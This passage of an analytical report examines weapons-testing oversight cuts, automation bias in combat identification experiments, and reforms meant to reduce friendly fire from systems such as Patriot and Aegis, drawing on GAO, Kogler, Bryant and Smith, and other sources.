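The directive gives an important role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges independently whether major weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

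In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, Democrats in Congress cited GAO as the source for a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. However, GAO's own breakdown by team adds up to 89 posts before the cut and 30 after it. It also shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026, which the letter leaves out.

The gap is largest for weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track scheme. The directive's testing rules still apply to the rest, but the people who judge the results will often belong to the service that wants the weapon.

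Outsiders can also see less of the office's work because it has removed its public annual reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money. A separate office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

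### The argument for speed

Delay can also kill people, because soldiers waiting for a counter-drone weapon have to face drone attacks without it. Russia launched about 5,300 attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by CSIS's count. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force, who said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. Hegseth later issued a memo meant to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding these weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

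CSIS adds that armies learn by using their weapons, and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. This may overstate Russia's lead, because CSIS also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. But the general point is sound, since no test range can reproduce every place where a weapon will be used, and a weapon that arrives after the war is too late to protect anyone.

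Critics of the cuts worry that faults will go unrecorded. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". This weakens the argument about learning from use. A force will notice a missile that gets through, but it may never discover its false alarms if it counts whatever it destroys as hostile.

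The need for speed is a better argument for starting tests early than for employing fewer testers. CSIS wants experiments to begin now on American training grounds and to evaluate systematically how the systems fail. An army could also run identification software on live radar data with no weapon connected. A radar that detects 1,000 friendly flights a day would record 30,000 in a month, though many would be the same aircraft on the same routes. Such a test would measure false alarms where the system will operate, but it would include few hostile targets, so testers would still have to measure misses another way.

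In December 2025 GAO similarly urged the Pentagon to involve testers early and to test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By the following August it had not acted on any of them, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

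## Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

Tests before use will miss some faults, so armed forces also rely on people to reject a machine's false alarms. How well this works depends on how often people accept false alerts, a rate that can be far higher than their ordinary error rate.

### Two errors in a row

Suppose a machine raises false alarms on 2% of harmless tracks, and a person working alone would call 5% of harmless tracks hostile. The battery fires only if both judge a track hostile. If their errors are independent, the battery attacks 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, of harmless tracks. If the person instead accepts 60% of the machine's false alarms, the battery attacks 1.2%, twelve times as many.

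The table applies this to the earlier air-defence example, with 100 hostile tracks in 10,000 and a machine that detects 95 of them.

| The person accepts | Missiles engaged | Harmless tracks attacked | Attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 90% of true alerts and 60% of false ones | 86 | 119 | 42% |
| 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 86 | 10 | 90% |

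The weak check in the middle row prevents 79 mistaken attacks, but it lets nine more missiles through. Most of the battery's attacks are still on harmless aircraft, even though a person has approved each one.

Automation bias is one reason people accept so many false alarms. Another is that the same aircraft can mislead both the machine and the person. Suppose 4% of friendly aircraft are descending steeply towards the battery. The machine raises a false alarm on half of these and on no others, so its false-alarm rate is 2%. A person who never sees the machine's answer mistakes 80% of the steeply descending aircraft for missiles and just under 2% of the rest, or 5% overall. The machine's false alarms all involve steeply descending aircraft, so the person has an 80% chance of making the same mistake.

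If a reviewer mistakes a steeply descending jet for a missile without being influenced by the machine, teaching them to be more sceptical of machines wouldn't help. They need evidence that distinguishes the two.

### Soldiers with an unreliable aid

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, Kogler (2003) tested how twelve US military police officers used an aid that could recognise friendly targets. The officers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in 2002. Each run had five friendly targets in standard Army camouflage and ten enemy targets in a striped pattern. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless someone hit it.

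In some runs, the soldiers could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown". One version of the aid recognised all five friends. Another, which Kogler called 60% reliable, recognised three and gave "unknown" for the other two. Both versions gave "unknown" for every enemy. Kogler told the soldiers before each run which version they had. They also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light; the darkest setting was roughly like dusk.

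With the perfect aid, the soldiers didn't shoot a single friend in 180 appearances. With the 60% aid they shot 38. Nobody shot more than two friends in any run with this aid, and it failed to recognise exactly two each time, so the soldiers probably shot only friends it had missed. On that assumption, the results show how often they accepted its mistakes:

| Light through the goggles | Friends shot with no aid | Unrecognised friends shot with the 60% aid |
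|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| All | 83 of 180 (46%) | 38 of 72 (53%) |

The soldiers caught slightly less than half of the aid's mistakes. They missed the rest mostly because they couldn't tell the camouflage patterns apart, rather than because of automation bias. They shot almost as many friendly targets when they had no aid to defer to (middle column).

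The difference between 46% and 53% could easily be chance with so few soldiers. Even if it is real, the soldiers' behavior may have been sensible. Two-thirds of all the targets were enemies, but among the targets that the 60% aid labeled "unknown", ten out of twelve were enemies. A soldier who knew this had good reason to shoot a little more readily on hearing "unknown".

Other results fit automation bias better. After each run, the soldiers estimated how much they had relied on their own eyes. The average was 31% with the perfect aid and 42% with the 60% aid, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Visibility mattered much more, with soldiers reporting 54% reliance on their eyes through the clearest goggles and 18% through the darkest. It makes sense to depend more on an aid when you can't see, but that was also when the soldiers were least able to notice its mistakes.

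The aid may also have reduced the time soldiers spent looking. Kogler expected the extra step to slow them down, but they took an average of 3.3 seconds to fire at an enemy with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it. Questioning the target took 1.9 of those 3.3 seconds. Kogler concludes that the aid made the decision itself faster. A faster decision is good if the aid's answer is right, but the soldiers may have been listening for that answer when they would otherwise have been studying the target.

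### Whether it helps to know the error rate

People are poor at judging an automated aid's reliability for themselves. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) showed college students pictures of military terrain, some containing a camouflaged soldier. The students had help from an automated detector that was right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. By Kogler's account, over-reliance on the detector exceeded under-reliance even when it was least reliable, and the students weren't especially sensitive to its reliability.

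In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used signal detection theory to work out how much a person should rely on an aid, which researchers need to know before they can say that someone relies on it too much. Suppose half of 100 figures are hostile and an aid recognises 80% of the friends. It then gives "unknown" for 50 enemies and 10 friends, so 83% of the unknown figures are hostile. If it recognises only 40% of the friends, it gives "unknown" for 50 enemies and 30 friends, and only 63% are hostile. By the formula for the best threshold, a shooter with the worse aid should require evidence three times as strong before firing on an unknown figure. Someone who uses the same threshold with both aids is relying too much or too little on at least one of them.

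Wang and colleagues tested 24 people in a simulated shooting task and told half of them how reliable the aid was. Those who were told adjusted their thresholds more appropriately. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian research project that included this experiment, reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. People who trusted the aid more also relied on it more, but their reliance was not closely related to how reliable they believed it was.

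This is good evidence for telling operators the error rate. Knowing how many answers are wrong can help them choose a better threshold for shooting, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. If 83% of unknown figures are hostile and the shooter can barely see them, the best threshold may lead the shooter to fire on nearly all of them, including the friends.

In their 2011 report, Bryant and Smith described an experiment in which a warning didn't help. They gave 24 volunteers a simulated handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots, and discarded one volunteer's data because of very poor performance. The map was up to date in the first block, ten seconds late in the next two, and up to date again in the last. The researchers told the volunteers about the delay only before the third block. False alarms rose sharply in both delayed blocks, with no significant difference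 between them, and fell again when the delay ended.

Knowing that a dot is ten seconds old doesn't show where the soldier is now. At a normal walking pace he could be about 14 metres away, in any direction, and the volunteer would see a man with no dot beside him. To use the warning, the volunteers would have had to work out each dot's movement while deciding whether to shoot. They could have ignored the map instead, but they may have learned to rely on it in the first block, when it was always right. Everyone also did the blocks in the same order, so some may have carried a habit from the second block into the third.

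The volunteers hit over 90% of the enemies in every block, and Bryant and Smith found no significant change in d′, a measure of how well the volunteers could tell enemies from others. The delay may still have reduced that ability. If false alarms rise while hits stay the same, d′ must fall, so the study may have had too few people to detect the change.

Displaying the aid's reliability during the task may be more useful than giving a warning beforehand. Bryant reports that in another experiment from the Canadian project, participants were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol on the display faded as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's answer with its reliability than when it showed the two separately. Such a display would be most useful if it could show when a particular answer was doubtful, for instance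 because the position data was old.

Telling people about a machine's bias may even lead them to copy it. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes a later Canadian study of software that detects targets for a shooter. The researchers told participants how reliable the software was and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, said that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. His short account gives no false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show whether more civilians were shot as a result.

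### Changing a correct answer

One possible safeguard is to have the person decide before seeing the machine's answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Over 500 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, and had to recall whether it was marked enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answers.

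People usually reversed their answer when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, although they would have lost nothing by ignoring the robot. A person's first answer therefore gives little protection if they can change it. A force could instead record the first answer and send every disagreement to someone with another source of evidence.

Participants had to rely on a fading memory of a picture, which probably made them easier to persuade than a crew watching a live track. They could judge the robot's competence only from its manner and their existing beliefs about artificial intelligence.

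Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a machine or a person. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking a machine's answers, though the study can't show this because it compared people who already differed in what they knew.

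An alert can also change what a person sees, as it may have done on *Vincennes*. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. Before some blocks of trials, they read a briefing that warned of a general threat. The warning made them more likely to judge soldiers hostile, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy when a soldier really was hostile, and there was weak evidence that it increased false alarms. A false alert warns a crew about one specific track, so its effect could be larger, though the experiment didn't test that.

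### How people judge without a machine

The 5% false-alarm rate in this section's opening example may be too low. In their 2009 report, Bryant and Smith had volunteers tell simulated soldiers apart by uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. The volunteers shot over 80% of the enemies but also 15 to 25% of the friends. The volunteers had no aid and saw the figures one at a time.

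Bryant and Smith tested what happens when a cue becomes unreliable. Each block had ten friends and ten enemies, and in most blocks two of the friends or two of the enemies each had one feature that belonged to the other side, such as the wrong uniform. Neither the false-alarm rate nor d′ changed significantly. Bryant had reported in a project summary a few months earlier that false alarms increased when friends had uncertain features, but the full analysis doesn't support this.

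The experiment was unlikely to detect such an effect. If people shot 20% of ordinary friends and 50% of friends in enemy uniform, two altered figures out of ten would raise the average only from 20% to 26%. The results therefore don't show that misleading features are harmless.

In both reports, Bryant and Smith label a positive c as a tendency to fire, which contradicts the formula they print. The results suggest that the mistake differs between the reports. In 2009, c was highest in blocks where people shot fewer enemies, so the formula is right and the labels are reversed. In 2011, c rose when false alarms increased and hits stayed high, so the labels are right and the formula has the wrong sign.

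Correcting the labels reverses one of the 2009 conclusions. Bryant and Smith thought that when some enemies looked like friends, people lowered their threshold for firing in order to catch them. With the corrected labels, people held fire more in those blocks. They may not have changed their threshold, since two enemies in friendly uniforms would escape more often even if the threshold stayed the same.

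In 2011, Bryant and Smith also found that volunteers leaned towards firing when they had an up-to-date map, but this didn't happen with the same kind of map in their next experiment. Volunteers in earlier pilot studies had been so worried about shooting friends that the researchers told later volunteers the enemy was on its way to attack an orphanage. These instructions probably affected the threshold for firing too, so a measured threshold may depend as much on the briefing as on the aid.

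### The case for using aids

An aid can cause some mistakes and still prevent many more. These are Kogler's results for all three kinds of goggles together:

| Aid | Enemies shot | Friends shot | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 46% | 1.2 |
| Recognises 60% of friends | 88% | 21% | 2.0 |
| Recognises every friend | 91% | 0% | too high to calculate |

In this experiment, the aid that failed to recognise two friends in five still cut total friendly fire by more than half, and the soldiers shot no fewer enemies. Kogler warns that a less reliable system may increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it. But if soldiers always shot 53% of the friends an aid failed to recognise, the aid would need to recognise only about one friend in eight to do better than no aid.

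Bryant and Smith (2011) tested 24 volunteers with no aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF device and with an up-to-date map of friendly positions. Both aids significantly increased hits, reduced false alarms and raised d′, and neither was significantly better than the other. Hollands told Motherboard that people detected targets much better with the automatic detector than without it, whatever its bias. However, finding more targets is not the same as identifying them correctly.

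Kogler's aid and the two that Bryant and Smith tested could only identify friends. When one of them failed, the shooter had to rely on his own judgement, perhaps with a little false confidence. Patriot's computer made a more dangerous error when it labelled the Tornado a missile, because it gave the crew a reason to fire at an aircraft they might otherwise have left alone. So the evidence that friend-recognising aids save lives doesn't show that software for identifying enemies will do the same.

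More accurate machines could reduce mistaken attacks even if people checked them less carefully. Suppose engineers cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, and the crew comes to trust the machine so much that it accepts 95% of false alarms rather than 60%. The battery would then attack 0.19% of harmless tracks instead of 1.2%. But the crew would catch only one false alarm in 20, so its check would offer little protection if the machine became less accurate in a new place.

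### What makes a check independent

The evidence from the rifle range suggests that a human checker needs a good source of information other than the machine. Kogler's soldiers had the same aid and instructions throughout. With the clearest goggles, they held fire on 15 of the 24 friends that the aid had missed, but with the darkest they held fire on only seven. A second officer looking at the same radar track adds little, but a call to the headquarters that keeps the flight schedule could expose an error that isn't visible on the screen.

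Some human checks use different evidence from the machine's but don't test its conclusion. One Israeli intelligence officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. This could catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother, and it couldn't show whether Lavender was right to mark the owner as a militant. The IDF says its analysts must verify each target independently.

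Extra time helps only if the person can use it to learn something. The Tornado would have changed its flight path if the Patriot crew had waited, but the operators in Kabul watched Ahmadi for eight hours and grew more confident in their mistaken judgment. In Kogler's experiment, the targets disappeared after three or four seconds, which left no time for a second opinion.

The person also needs the authority to refuse, and the system shouldn't fire unless someone actively approves. If it fires by default, a distracted or uncertain operator has the same effect as one who agrees. None of these experiments tested what happens when refusing has consequences. Lavender's operators said a superior demanded more targets, but the volunteers had no such pressure, and nobody would die if they wrongly held fire.

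Finally, crews need to know about faults that affect the track in front of them. Patriot crews learned little about false alarms in training, and the new watch on *Gettysburg* didn't know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. When a track doesn't reply to IFF, the crew needs to know whether its own interrogator is working at the time, which it can't learn from an average error rate measured in tests.

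A force could insert false alerts into exercises to measure how often its crews accept them. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Estimating the acceptance rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 false alerts, or more if the same few people handled them all. The crews should also see many correct alerts in between, because people who expect a trick will check more carefully than they would on an ordinary watch.

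### Who took part

Few of the people in these experiments had ever done the job the researchers were studying, and none of the experiments tested air-defence crews. Dzindolet and colleagues tested college students. Bryant and Smith recruited employees of their research agency, students who worked there and people from local universities. Kogler's military police could shoot well, but they were 19 to 25 years old and seven of the twelve had only a year's experience. The 28 reservists were trained soldiers, but they too were playing a computer game.

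Experienced operators might catch more of the machine's mistakes because they know what normal traffic looks like and have seen equipment fail, but they might catch fewer if they have learned to trust the machine through years of correct alerts or training like that of the Patriot crews.

Enemies were also unusually common in the experiments. They made up half the figures in Bryant and Smith's 2009 study and two-thirds of the targets at Kogler's range. Of the targets that the 60% aid labeled "unknown" at the range, 83% were enemies. If only one target in 100 had been an enemy, the same aid would have labeled as "unknown" all 100 enemies in 10,000 targets and 3,960 of the 9,900 friends. Only 2.5% of the unknown targets would have been enemies, so a soldier who had learned at the range that "unknown" usually means "enemy" would be wrong about almost all of them.

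## What has reduced friendly fire in practice?

Inquiries into friendly fire have recommended many changes since 2003, and armed forces have made some of them, but there is very little evidence of how well they worked. Devices that identify friendly vehicles have done well in trials. The US Air Force ended Patriot's friendly fire in the 2003 war by taking control of its launches, but Patriot fired no more missiles at all after that. For most other measures, the only evidence is someone's opinion that they would help.

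| Measure | Mistake it should prevent | What it can cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force permission for each Patriot launch | A battery fires at a friendly jet on its own judgement | A missile arrives before permission does | No later shootdowns in that war, but no launches either |
| Narrower missile criteria | A computer labels a jet as a missile | The computer misses an unexpected type of missile | British recommendation |
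| IFF check after take-off | A crew flies a mission with a dead transponder | Time and radio traffic | British recommendation |
| Cockpit warning of IFF failure | A crew returns without knowing about the fault | False warnings divert healthy aircraft | British recommendation |
| Mode 5 encryption | An enemy passes as a friend | Friends without the codes can't answer | Equipment tests |
| Shared air picture | A battery fires at an aircraft that others have identified | Wrong labels spread too | US recommendation |
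| Safe corridors | A battery fires at a returning aircraft | An enemy may use the corridor | US recommendation |
| Treating silence as "unknown" | A broken transponder counts as a sign of attack | An attacker gets closer | A critic's argument |
| Ground identification devices | A gunner fires at a friendly vehicle | Armies must equip many vehicles, including allies' | Successful trials |

### Patriot's criteria and firing rules

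The RAF's board of inquiry wanted "much tauter" criteria for anti-radiation missiles, so that the computer would label fewer landing jets as missiles. But with tauter criteria, the computer could miss a missile the enemy had bought in secret, so someone has to revise the criteria for each war. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the US Army reported that new software was better at identifying and classifying objects in the air. It didn't say whether the criteria had become narrower and gave no error rates.

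Commanders also tightened the firing rules. They first kept launchers on standby, but this did not save the F/A-18. The Air Force then insisted on authorising every launch, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that it still did. A crew that has misread its screen now needs approval from someone with a wider view of the airspace, but it can't stop a ballistic missile if approval comes too late.

Britain has tried to estimate how much this kind of caution limits air defences. *Ministry of Defence* (2002), a report by the National Audit Office, describes two short-range air-defence systems that British forces took to Kosovo in 1999. Neither could identify aircraft well enough to be used freely, so commanders put them on "weapons hold", which allowed them to fire only in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence estimated that a third system, Rapier, would work at only 25% of its full capability under similar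 limits. Even this rule wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

The Army also changed its training. According to Hawley, it now accepts that Patriot can be wrong and teaches crews how to question the computer's label for a track. But courses are not much longer, and operators still leave the job before they become fully proficient. In operational tests of new software, crews and computers still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script. These tests are the most direct evidence on the Army's reforms, and they are discouraging, but Hawley gives no counts, so the mistakes may have become rarer.

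Retraining also won't be enough if, as Ding argues in *Machine Failing*, the problem lay in how the software was developed.

### Finding a dead transponder

The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted controllers to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, to catch faults that appeared between the ground test and take-off. The commander also wanted the cockpit warning to come on for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was implementing the recommendations, but its summary came too early to include any results.

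Suppose 2% of friendly aircraft would take off with a dead transponder and another 1% lose theirs in flight. In the earlier example of 100 hostile tracks and 9,900 friendly ones, 297 friendly aircraft would be silent, and a silent track would have about a 25% chance of being hostile. If the preflight check catches all the failures present before takeoff and ground staff repair them, only 99 friendly aircraft are silent, and the chance rises to about 50%. The check protects 198 aircraft, but it also gives crews more reason to suspect the other 99.

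A cockpit warning could help those 99, as long as their crews have clear instructions for flying home without IFF. It can't help when the fault is on the ground, such as the missing Mode 1 codes at the battery that shot down the Tornado.

Queries can also stop an aircraft's transponder from replying. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites a briefing by the US Army's centre for lessons learned, which reported that transponders had jammed in earlier tests and exercises because they received too many requests. One check after take-off adds little to this load, but dozens of batteries repeatedly querying the same aircraft could add a lot.

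### Mode 5

Mode 5 is the more strongly encrypted successor to Mode 4. The National Audit Office warned in 2002 that Britain's new Mode 4 equipment didn't encrypt its information to a high standard, so other forces might be able to corrupt it. Better encryption mainly prevents misses, because it stops an enemy from imitating a friendly reply. Mode 5 reduces false alarms only if its equipment also replies more reliably, and unreliable replies were the problem in 2003.

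Encryption can add false alarms when allies fight together. British officials were wary of sharing their codes with countries outside NATO, and an encrypted query can't distinguish an ally without the codes from an enemy.

Progress was slow. NATO was still writing the Mode 5 standard in 2002. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports that the Army began operational tests of a Patriot upgrade in September 2016, 13 years after the shootdowns. The upgrade was meant to improve Mode 5 and combat identification and to reduce false tracks. DOT&E also lists successful intercepts of nine test targets, eight missiles and one aircraft. These intercepts show that Patriot can hit its targets, but to learn about friendly fire, testers also need friendly aircraft that the system might wrongly select.

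In 2024, the IFF system on *Gettysburg* sometimes failed to display Mode 5 information, so stronger encryption would not have helped its crew at those moments.

### Corridors and shared air pictures

In its briefing, the Army said that electronic identification had shown "low reliability" and recommended relying more on procedures, such as safe areas for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for aircraft returning to base. If batteries don't fire into a corridor, an aircraft inside it is safe from them even if its transponder has failed.

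If 95% of the 9,900 friendly aircraft use the corridor, only 495 are at risk from the batteries. But if the enemy sends ten of its 100 missiles down the corridor, the batteries may let all ten through. Pilots also have to reach the corridor, perhaps in a damaged aircraft, and battery crews may grow more suspicious of anyone who flies outside it.

Corridors also depend on good planning. Government Executive mentions a report that the Tornado had failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. But the British board found that the aircraft had followed the published procedures, which didn't account for the Patriot batteries.

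A shared air picture protects aircraft wherever they fly. By December 2004 the Army was adding satellite radios to Patriot battalion command posts, which gave them voice and data links to higher headquarters. Through these links, a battalion could learn that a silent track was a friendly jet. However, the battery that shot down the Tornado had a poor link to its own battalion, so it would have needed a better connection there too.

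Sharing information also spreads mistakes, as happened when a sailor aboard *Vincennes* put the mistaken F-14 label on the large display. The systems also have to match the tracks that refer to the same object. The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that American air-defence systems were "a long way" from routinely exchanging and matching their data.

### Treating silence as "unknown"

The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes Postol's objection that Patriot had no reason to fire at any aircraft in 2003 because Iraq's air force was grounded. On this view, an aircraft that doesn't answer should stay "unknown" until the crew has better evidence. The crew may lose time looking for that evidence, a delay that matters most when real attackers are common.

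A rule about unknown aircraft would have achieved less in 2003 than it seems. The Defense Science Board says that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. The crew fired at the Tornado because the computer had classified it as a missile, so the rule wouldn't have applied. The programmers would have had to stop the computer from treating silence as evidence of a missile.

Labelling a track "unknown" isn't enough to prevent friendly fire either. *Gettysburg*'s crew saw the two jets labelled "unknown" and fired at both. Crews also need a rule that specifies what further evidence they must have before firing at an unknown track.

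### The Navy's repairs after *Gettysburg*

Navy officers told TWZ in December 2025 that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown, and that its training organisation had introduced 15 initiatives. One officer said that the IFF problem found on *Gettysburg* existed "across the board" and that the Navy was still making repairs.

The Navy has identified a fault and paid to fix it, which goes further than a recommendation. But the officers gave no figures for how often IFF failed before or after the repairs, and they didn't say whether crews who had done the new training made fewer mistakes.

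A period without friendly fire wouldn't soon show that the faults had been fixed. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. If each ship has a one-in-30 chance of firing on a friendly jet during such a campaign, 30 more ships with the same faults would still have a 36% chance of no incident. The Navy would learn faster by counting how often its ships correctly label known friendly aircraft flying past. It can do this every day, although a correct label doesn't prove that the crew would hold fire.

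### Why ground vehicles had to wait

According to Army Technology, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War, and the US government made automated identification a priority. In 1995 the US Army announced that its Battlefield Combat Identification System had met its requirements. In 2003 the manufacturer, Raytheon, said that a successor could recognise friendly vehicles more than three miles away with over 98% accuracy. Nine countries joined trials of such equipment in England in 2005, and more trials followed in 2007 and 2008. By then Army Technology was asking why the technology had taken so long to reach the front line.

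Britain had a similar experience. In 1994 a parliamentary committee called for the faults in the country's identification equipment to be fixed "as a matter of the greatest urgency". A prototype for vehicles did well in a trial in September 2001, but by March 2002 the proposal to equip an armoured brigade with it still hadn't passed its first approval stage. A year later, one British tank fired on another outside Basra and killed two soldiers.

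According to the National Audit Office, £396 million of the £398 million for combat identification equipment and research went to a new IFF system for aircraft, ships and air defences, and £2.4 million to vehicles. Yet 46% of the friendly-fire incidents in the Ministry of Defence's database of twentieth-century wars involved only ground units.

This imbalance arose partly because an army has far more vehicles than an air force has aircraft, so each vehicle's device has to be cheap. The aircraft system was also harder to postpone because it had to meet civil aviation rules.

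Another problem with vehicle devices is that they work only if both the shooter and the target carry one. If an army fits them to half its vehicles at random, they cover only a quarter of the encounters between those vehicles. If it fits them to 90%, they cover 81%. The first buyers therefore get little protection, and each ally has a reason to wait for the others. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, published in 2007, found that the vehicle system had been held up for six years waiting for allies to decide. It also found that over half of Britain's programmes for combat identification equipment had been delayed, deferred or reduced in scope over four years.

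Nobody in the ministry had the power to push the project through. The official responsible for combat identification had no budget and no direct authority over staff. The delay was also easier to accept because new radios and blue-force tracking from other projects would show roughly where friendly units were. The committee objected that such information arrives too late to identify a particular target.

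The committee proposed that Britain buy a smaller national system if its allies couldn't agree. This makes sense because equipping a whole brigade gives good coverage inside it, since its vehicles meet each other far more often than chance would predict. In a reply that DefenceTalk published, the ministry said the programme was making progress and added, "we are considering how soon we can proceed with it".

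The cheapest measure was a printed card on combat identification. The ministry printed 60,000 for the 2003 war, but supply problems kept them from front-line troops. Troops later received them before deployment, and the committee asked the ministry to find out whether the cards had helped.

### Why the counts prove so little

Patriot shot down two friendly jets in about 41,000 flights. If the next 41,000 had passed without a loss, the fixes would have looked successful, but the chance of this at an unchanged rate is about 14%. Two losses are also too few to establish the original rate. If the rate never changed, the chance that both losses fall within the first 41,000 of N flights is

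(41,000 ÷ N)²

This drops to 5% when N is about 183,000. So the Army would need about 142,000 more flights without a loss to have fairly good evidence of any improvement, and even then it wouldn't know which fix caused it.

Reforms look more effective than they are because forces usually change their rules after a run of accidents. Accidents tend to become less frequent after a run of bad luck, even without reform.

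The number of flights is only a rough measure of exposure, which depends on how many friendly aircraft pass a battery that is able and allowed to fire. When the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire, the danger to each flight fell immediately, although the same jets were flying past the same radars. The number of batteries in 2003 is also uncertain, since the Army counted 54 and the Defense Science Board put the figure at up to 62.

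Percentages of casualties are no better for comparing wars. The 35 deaths in 1991 were 24% of American battle deaths. If Iraq had killed 1,000 more Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 3%.

Friendly-fire deaths can be hard to count. Army Technology says that an American attack on British vehicles in March 2003 killed two soldiers, but the Public Accounts Committee says one. When a British marine died in his landing craft two days later, investigators first had to work out whether the enemy had fired. They finished within eight months, but the ministry took another 26 months to publish the report. By 2007 the ministry had built a database of such incidents, as MPs had asked, but it did not include allies' rates or civilian casualties.

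Exercises offer a better comparison because friendly fire is common in them and observers can count every engagement. In British army exercises in 1995, 12% of engagements would have hit friendly forces. An army would need about 350 independent engagements before introducing a measure and 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%. Soldiers may behave differently when they aren't under real fire, so success in exercises wouldn't prove that a measure works in war, but exercises could identify measures that fail even in training.

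### What the 2026 losses show

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during heavy Iranian attacks. US Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defences had hit them. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that specialists who studied images of the incident concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of them. All six crew members survived. There is still no full public explanation of why the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets.

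These losses show that friendly fire is still a serious danger to modern aircraft. No published evidence links Patriot or the Navy's system to them, so they don't show that Patriot's reforms or the Navy's repairs failed. One question for investigators is whether the Kuwaitis could query the jets in an encrypted mode, since Kuwait is outside NATO.

The losses also don't show that the danger has grown. At the 2003 rate of about one loss in 20,000 flights, we would expect four losses in about 82,000 flights. If the coalition has flown more than that, the rate has fallen. The comparison also depends on whether one counts jets or incidents. The four jets were lost in only two incidents, and three of the crews were flying together over the same defences, so their losses were not independent.

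Friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es lost in the campaign by September. This share, like the one for 1991, is high partly because the enemy caused so few losses.

Future counts of friendly fire may be harder to compare. Alex Abraham (2026) reports in Gulf News' *Iran war* that after the F-16 went down in December, the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term isn't limited to hits on friendly forces, so it could also describe an attack on civilians.

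## What has reduced attacks on misidentified civilians?

An army can fit its vehicles with devices that identify them as friendly when queried, but civilians don't carry such devices. Much of what outsiders know about how troops come to attack misidentified civilians comes from Larry Lewis, who studied American operations for the Joint Staff and the research organisation CNA. CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

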